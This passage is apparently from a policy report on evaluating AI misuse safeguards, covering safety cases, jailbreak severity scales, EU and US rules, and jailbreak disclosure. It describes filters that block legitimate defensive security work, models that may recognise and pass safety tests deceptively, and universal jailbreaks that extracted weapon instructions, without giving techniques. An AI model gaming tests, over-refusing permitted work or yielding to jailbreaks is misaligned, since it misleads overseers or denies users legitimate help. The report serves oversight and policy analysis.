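The model holds the number of attempts per year fixed, but an assistant that makes an attack easier may also lead more people to try. If the number of attempts in the example doubled because of the assistant, expected successes would rise to 0.9 and the uplift would be $7.7 million, well over the threshold. Entering 200 attempts into the formula would understate the uplift, at $6.4 million, because it would also double the risk in the world without the assistant.

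The result also depends heavily on a few persistent people. In the example, they make ten of the 100 attempts but account for two thirds of the successes against the protected assistant. If they made 20 attempts instead, both with and without the assistant, the uplift would be $5.2 million. Nobody can observe such people reliably, so experts estimate how many there are.

A more basic problem is that the safety case may cover only novices. In Clymer and colleagues' case, the developer must show that helping novices along one route is the only way the model could raise the risk above the threshold. Yet the weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse reports already had relevant expertise, and members of a group can share what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members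 in jailbreaking. A model that is acceptably safe against lone novices may therefore still be dangerous when an organisation uses it.

The month allowed for repairs is enough only if attacks are slow. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need that long to make progress. The GAO investigators got information for an attack plan in less than 12 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's test network in 15.4 hours. A developer that took a month to respond to attacks this fast would be far too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question.

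Identity checks also matter, because they make it harder for banned users to return. The imagined developer uses strong checks, such as a government login service. According to Brinsa, the GAO investigators opened their accounts under false identities, and the operator of the service behind the virus research returned within days of a ban. A developer whose checks were that easy to evade would have to assume that each ban delays a user for far less time.

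Clymer and colleagues also assumed in 2025 that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can recognise tests make that assumption less secure. If a red team obtains harmful answers, however, that evidence doesn't depend on the assumption.

The method does not work for downloadable weights. Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing has to do so only once, after which E(r) no longer grows with the number of requests. The developer also can't ban the user, patch the model or withdraw it, so it can't keep the promise to act within a month. For such a release, the developer needs an inability case or an argument that society can withstand the misuse, for instance because defenders have already repaired the software that attackers would target.

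Despite these weaknesses, the safety case has a large advantage over a refusal rate because critics can see which number they disagree with and calculate how much it matters.

### Common standards for safeguards

If every developer chooses its own attackers, requests and graders, nobody can compare their safety cases. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) proposes a remedy for one domain. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance, and its report makes seven recommendations:

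- Developers should report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts.
- They should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once someone has.
- They should judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration.
- They should say how the requirements become stricter as the model gives more biological uplift.
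- They should report how they reassess and update the safeguards when new findings emerge.
- They should give vetted researchers access to capabilities that ordinary users don't get.
- If they relax the model's restrictions for those researchers, they should add other oversight.

Plain requests could form part of the shared benchmark, and the second recommendation adds information the benchmark lacks. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all the safeguards, including access controls and monitoring, and show which kinds of attacker they are adequate against. These levels would be more informative than a single grade like AILuminate's.

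The bypass results will be hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the red team's skill and budget. A standard would have to set both, or have the same outside team test every company's models.

MLCommons also wants developers to report results with and without attacks, and makes its jailbreak benchmark part of a repeating management cycle. FAR.AI instead proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. That makes it hard for a company to call the standard impractical, but a minimum based on current practice may be too low for more capable models.

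### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Counting jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that produces a rude poem as to one that produces a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a scale that grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

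These factors closely resemble three of the four in an earlier draft scale for cyber jailbreaks from Anthropic, which explains the scoring in detail:

| Factor in Anthropic's draft | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
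| Discoverability | Attackers can more easily find or obtain the technique |

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

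A dangerous answer to a plain request would score highly on two of these factors, since the user needs little skill and has no jailbreak to discover. Severity scales therefore make intended-use failures more informative by separating trivial lapses from those that give real help to anyone who asks. They can't make an intended-use test that finds no failures more informative, because it produces no jailbreak to grade.

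Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0. Scoring this way is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but it has the same weakness as judging an open-weight release only by the risk it adds. As more models become able to do something dangerous, each new jailbreak that allows it will score lower, even though the total danger may be rising.

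### Foreseeable misuse in law

Product safety law has long distinguished between how a maker intends a product to be used and how people will use it. A chair maker, for example, should expect someone to stand on the chair. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation defines a safe product by its risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", and EU machinery law includes readily predictable misuse in the maker's risk assessment.

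The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same distinction. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, for example in instructions and advertising. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They must estimate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the tests it requires must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics suited to that purpose. A provider could therefore have to consider misuse in its risk assessment without having to run an adversarial test for it.

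It is also debatable whether foreseeable misuse includes attempts by determined criminals. Typical product safety cases involve careless or impatient people, not someone who spends weeks defeating a safeguard. But the definition doesn't exclude deliberate harm, and after so many published jailbreaks a provider could hardly call such attempts unforeseeable.

Article 55 avoids this dispute by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and publishing the weights does not exempt a provider. An intended-use test alone can't satisfy this duty. But the article doesn't specify how skilled the attackers must be or how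 long they must try, and for Grok 4.5 that choice changed the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77%.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some detail, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking and retraining, and to tests that match what realistic misusers could get out of the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

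The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a draft from the standards agency NIST, advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, and have it under control before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. Such tests measure what a model can do but don't measure how well its safeguards prevent misuse.

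| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | What it asks for on misuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Businesses that make or sell consumer products in the EU | Safety in normal and reasonably foreseeable use | Binding since December 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Assessment of risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Original start date of August 2026 for most systems; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
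| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, and reduction of systemic risks | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026; models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Providers that sign it | Safeguards that withstand attack, and realistic tests of them | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
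| NIST AI 800-1 | Developers of powerful general-purpose models | Anticipation, measurement and management of misuse risk | Voluntary; second draft published in January 2025 |

Companies have begun to write separate documents for these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework still defines OpenAI's own approach to severe risks and may define catastrophe differently, so a reader needs to know which framework a safety claim refers to.

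Complying with a code or law does not guarantee adequate safety. The nonprofit METR (2025) published a sample company framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with some elements from California's frontier AI transparency law. METR says it does not believe this sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. An earlier version (METR, 2025) includes independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review at least once a year. These procedures are useful, but a company could follow all of them and still have a weak red team.

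### What developers report

A regulator or customer can apply these standards only if developers publish the right results. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls on companies to report dangerous capabilities before and after they add safeguards, and how well the safeguards resist attack. Comparing the two capability results shows how much the safeguards block when nobody tries to get around them, and the attack result shows how much of that protection remains under attack.

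Developers of late-2026 releases emphasise different results from among these. For GPT-6 Astra, the closed model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported an adversarial result, the 91.5% refusal rate on its own set of cyber jailbreaks. AISI supplied the capability result, measured with the safeguards off. Together, the two results show that the refusals limit access to a serious ability. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, and a refusal rate per request doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak that keeps working.

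The hacking score of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro fell after the company removed training material. This drop is evidence about the model's capability, rather than its plain refusal rate or attack success rate. Capability is more important to report when the weights can be downloaded, but developers should also publish the score after retraining, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

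Outside testers fill some of the gaps. Gray Swan publishes one report per model with all its results, and by 18 November it had attack results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. It keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026) and found that attackers with little skill succeeded almost every time in every domain. One of the weaknesses was already publicly known from the previous version of the model. Buyers could not have learned about these weaknesses from a plain refusal rate, however good.

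Even detailed company reports can be difficult to assess. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM reporting standard to check what the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed, included and omitted about their chemical and biological tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach top scores on the publicly described tests, while the methods and results of the other tests are often unclear. Companies may be withholding details that would help an attacker, but Epoch AI doubts that this fully explains the lack of clarity.

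A missing threshold is often the most serious gap in a safety case, because without one set in advance, a company can declare almost any red-team result acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

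### The costs of asking for more

Adversarial testing costs more than running a fixed list of questions, but the cost depends on what the testers need to show. FAR.AI found weaknesses in two leading models for less than $300 each. Showing that a strong model resists serious attackers takes weeks of expert work, and the developer described by Clymer and colleagues would also have to pay a red team for as long as the model is on sale. A small company could afford a test like FAR.AI's but probably not this longer testing. A rule could therefore require the expensive tests only for models whose capabilities would be dangerous without safeguards.

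Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cyber filters a wider "safety margin" than earlier models' filters had, so they block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The company says the filters stop a large fraction of low-risk requests, including some that would help people defend computer systems. It also intends the filters to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways to identify trusted users.

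Malicious requests are rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious and that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious request it receives. If regulators asked only for attack success rates, developers could improve their results by blocking more requests. GovAI proposes reporting wrongly blocked harmless prompts alongside safeguard performance, which would expose this overblocking.

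Publishing the results can help attackers. A jailbreak that works on several models remains dangerous until every affected company has fixed it, and a detailed account of harmful answers may itself be harmful. Testers can leave out both, because most readers can judge the result from the type of attack, the budget, the success rate and the date of the fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) discusses safeguards at this general level, including the known limitations of the ones its members use or study.

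Private reporting would reduce the hazard further, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the channels for it are poor. They wrote that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign an agreement that could bar them indefinitely from discussing the jailbreak, even after it was fixed. A researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models might not be allowed to warn the others. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement and permits coordinated publication.

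Other developers may give no substantive response to a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs users to feedback buttons inside its products, which have no place to describe how a jailbreak works. Google says it does this because such problems need long-term work by several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block some whole classes of jailbreak with a few examples.

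Companies also have reasons not to search thoroughly for flaws. A written record of a flaw could help someone sue them. Reports of a narrow cyber jailbreak preceded the US government's decision to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. If a company can lose its product by finding a flaw but faces no penalty for a weak test, a rule that requires only "adversarial testing" will encourage weak tests.

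Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their severity criteria, limit secrecy agreements and accept reports year-round. They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them consistently, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed period for repairs. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's existing process, though the tool still depends on companies choosing to respond.

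Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably gain work from stronger requirements. Companies that resist outside reports also have an interest, since confirmed jailbreaks damage their reputations. A clearinghouse independent of both testers and developers would make the severity grades easier to trust and give regulators a record of how long each company takes to fix a flaw.
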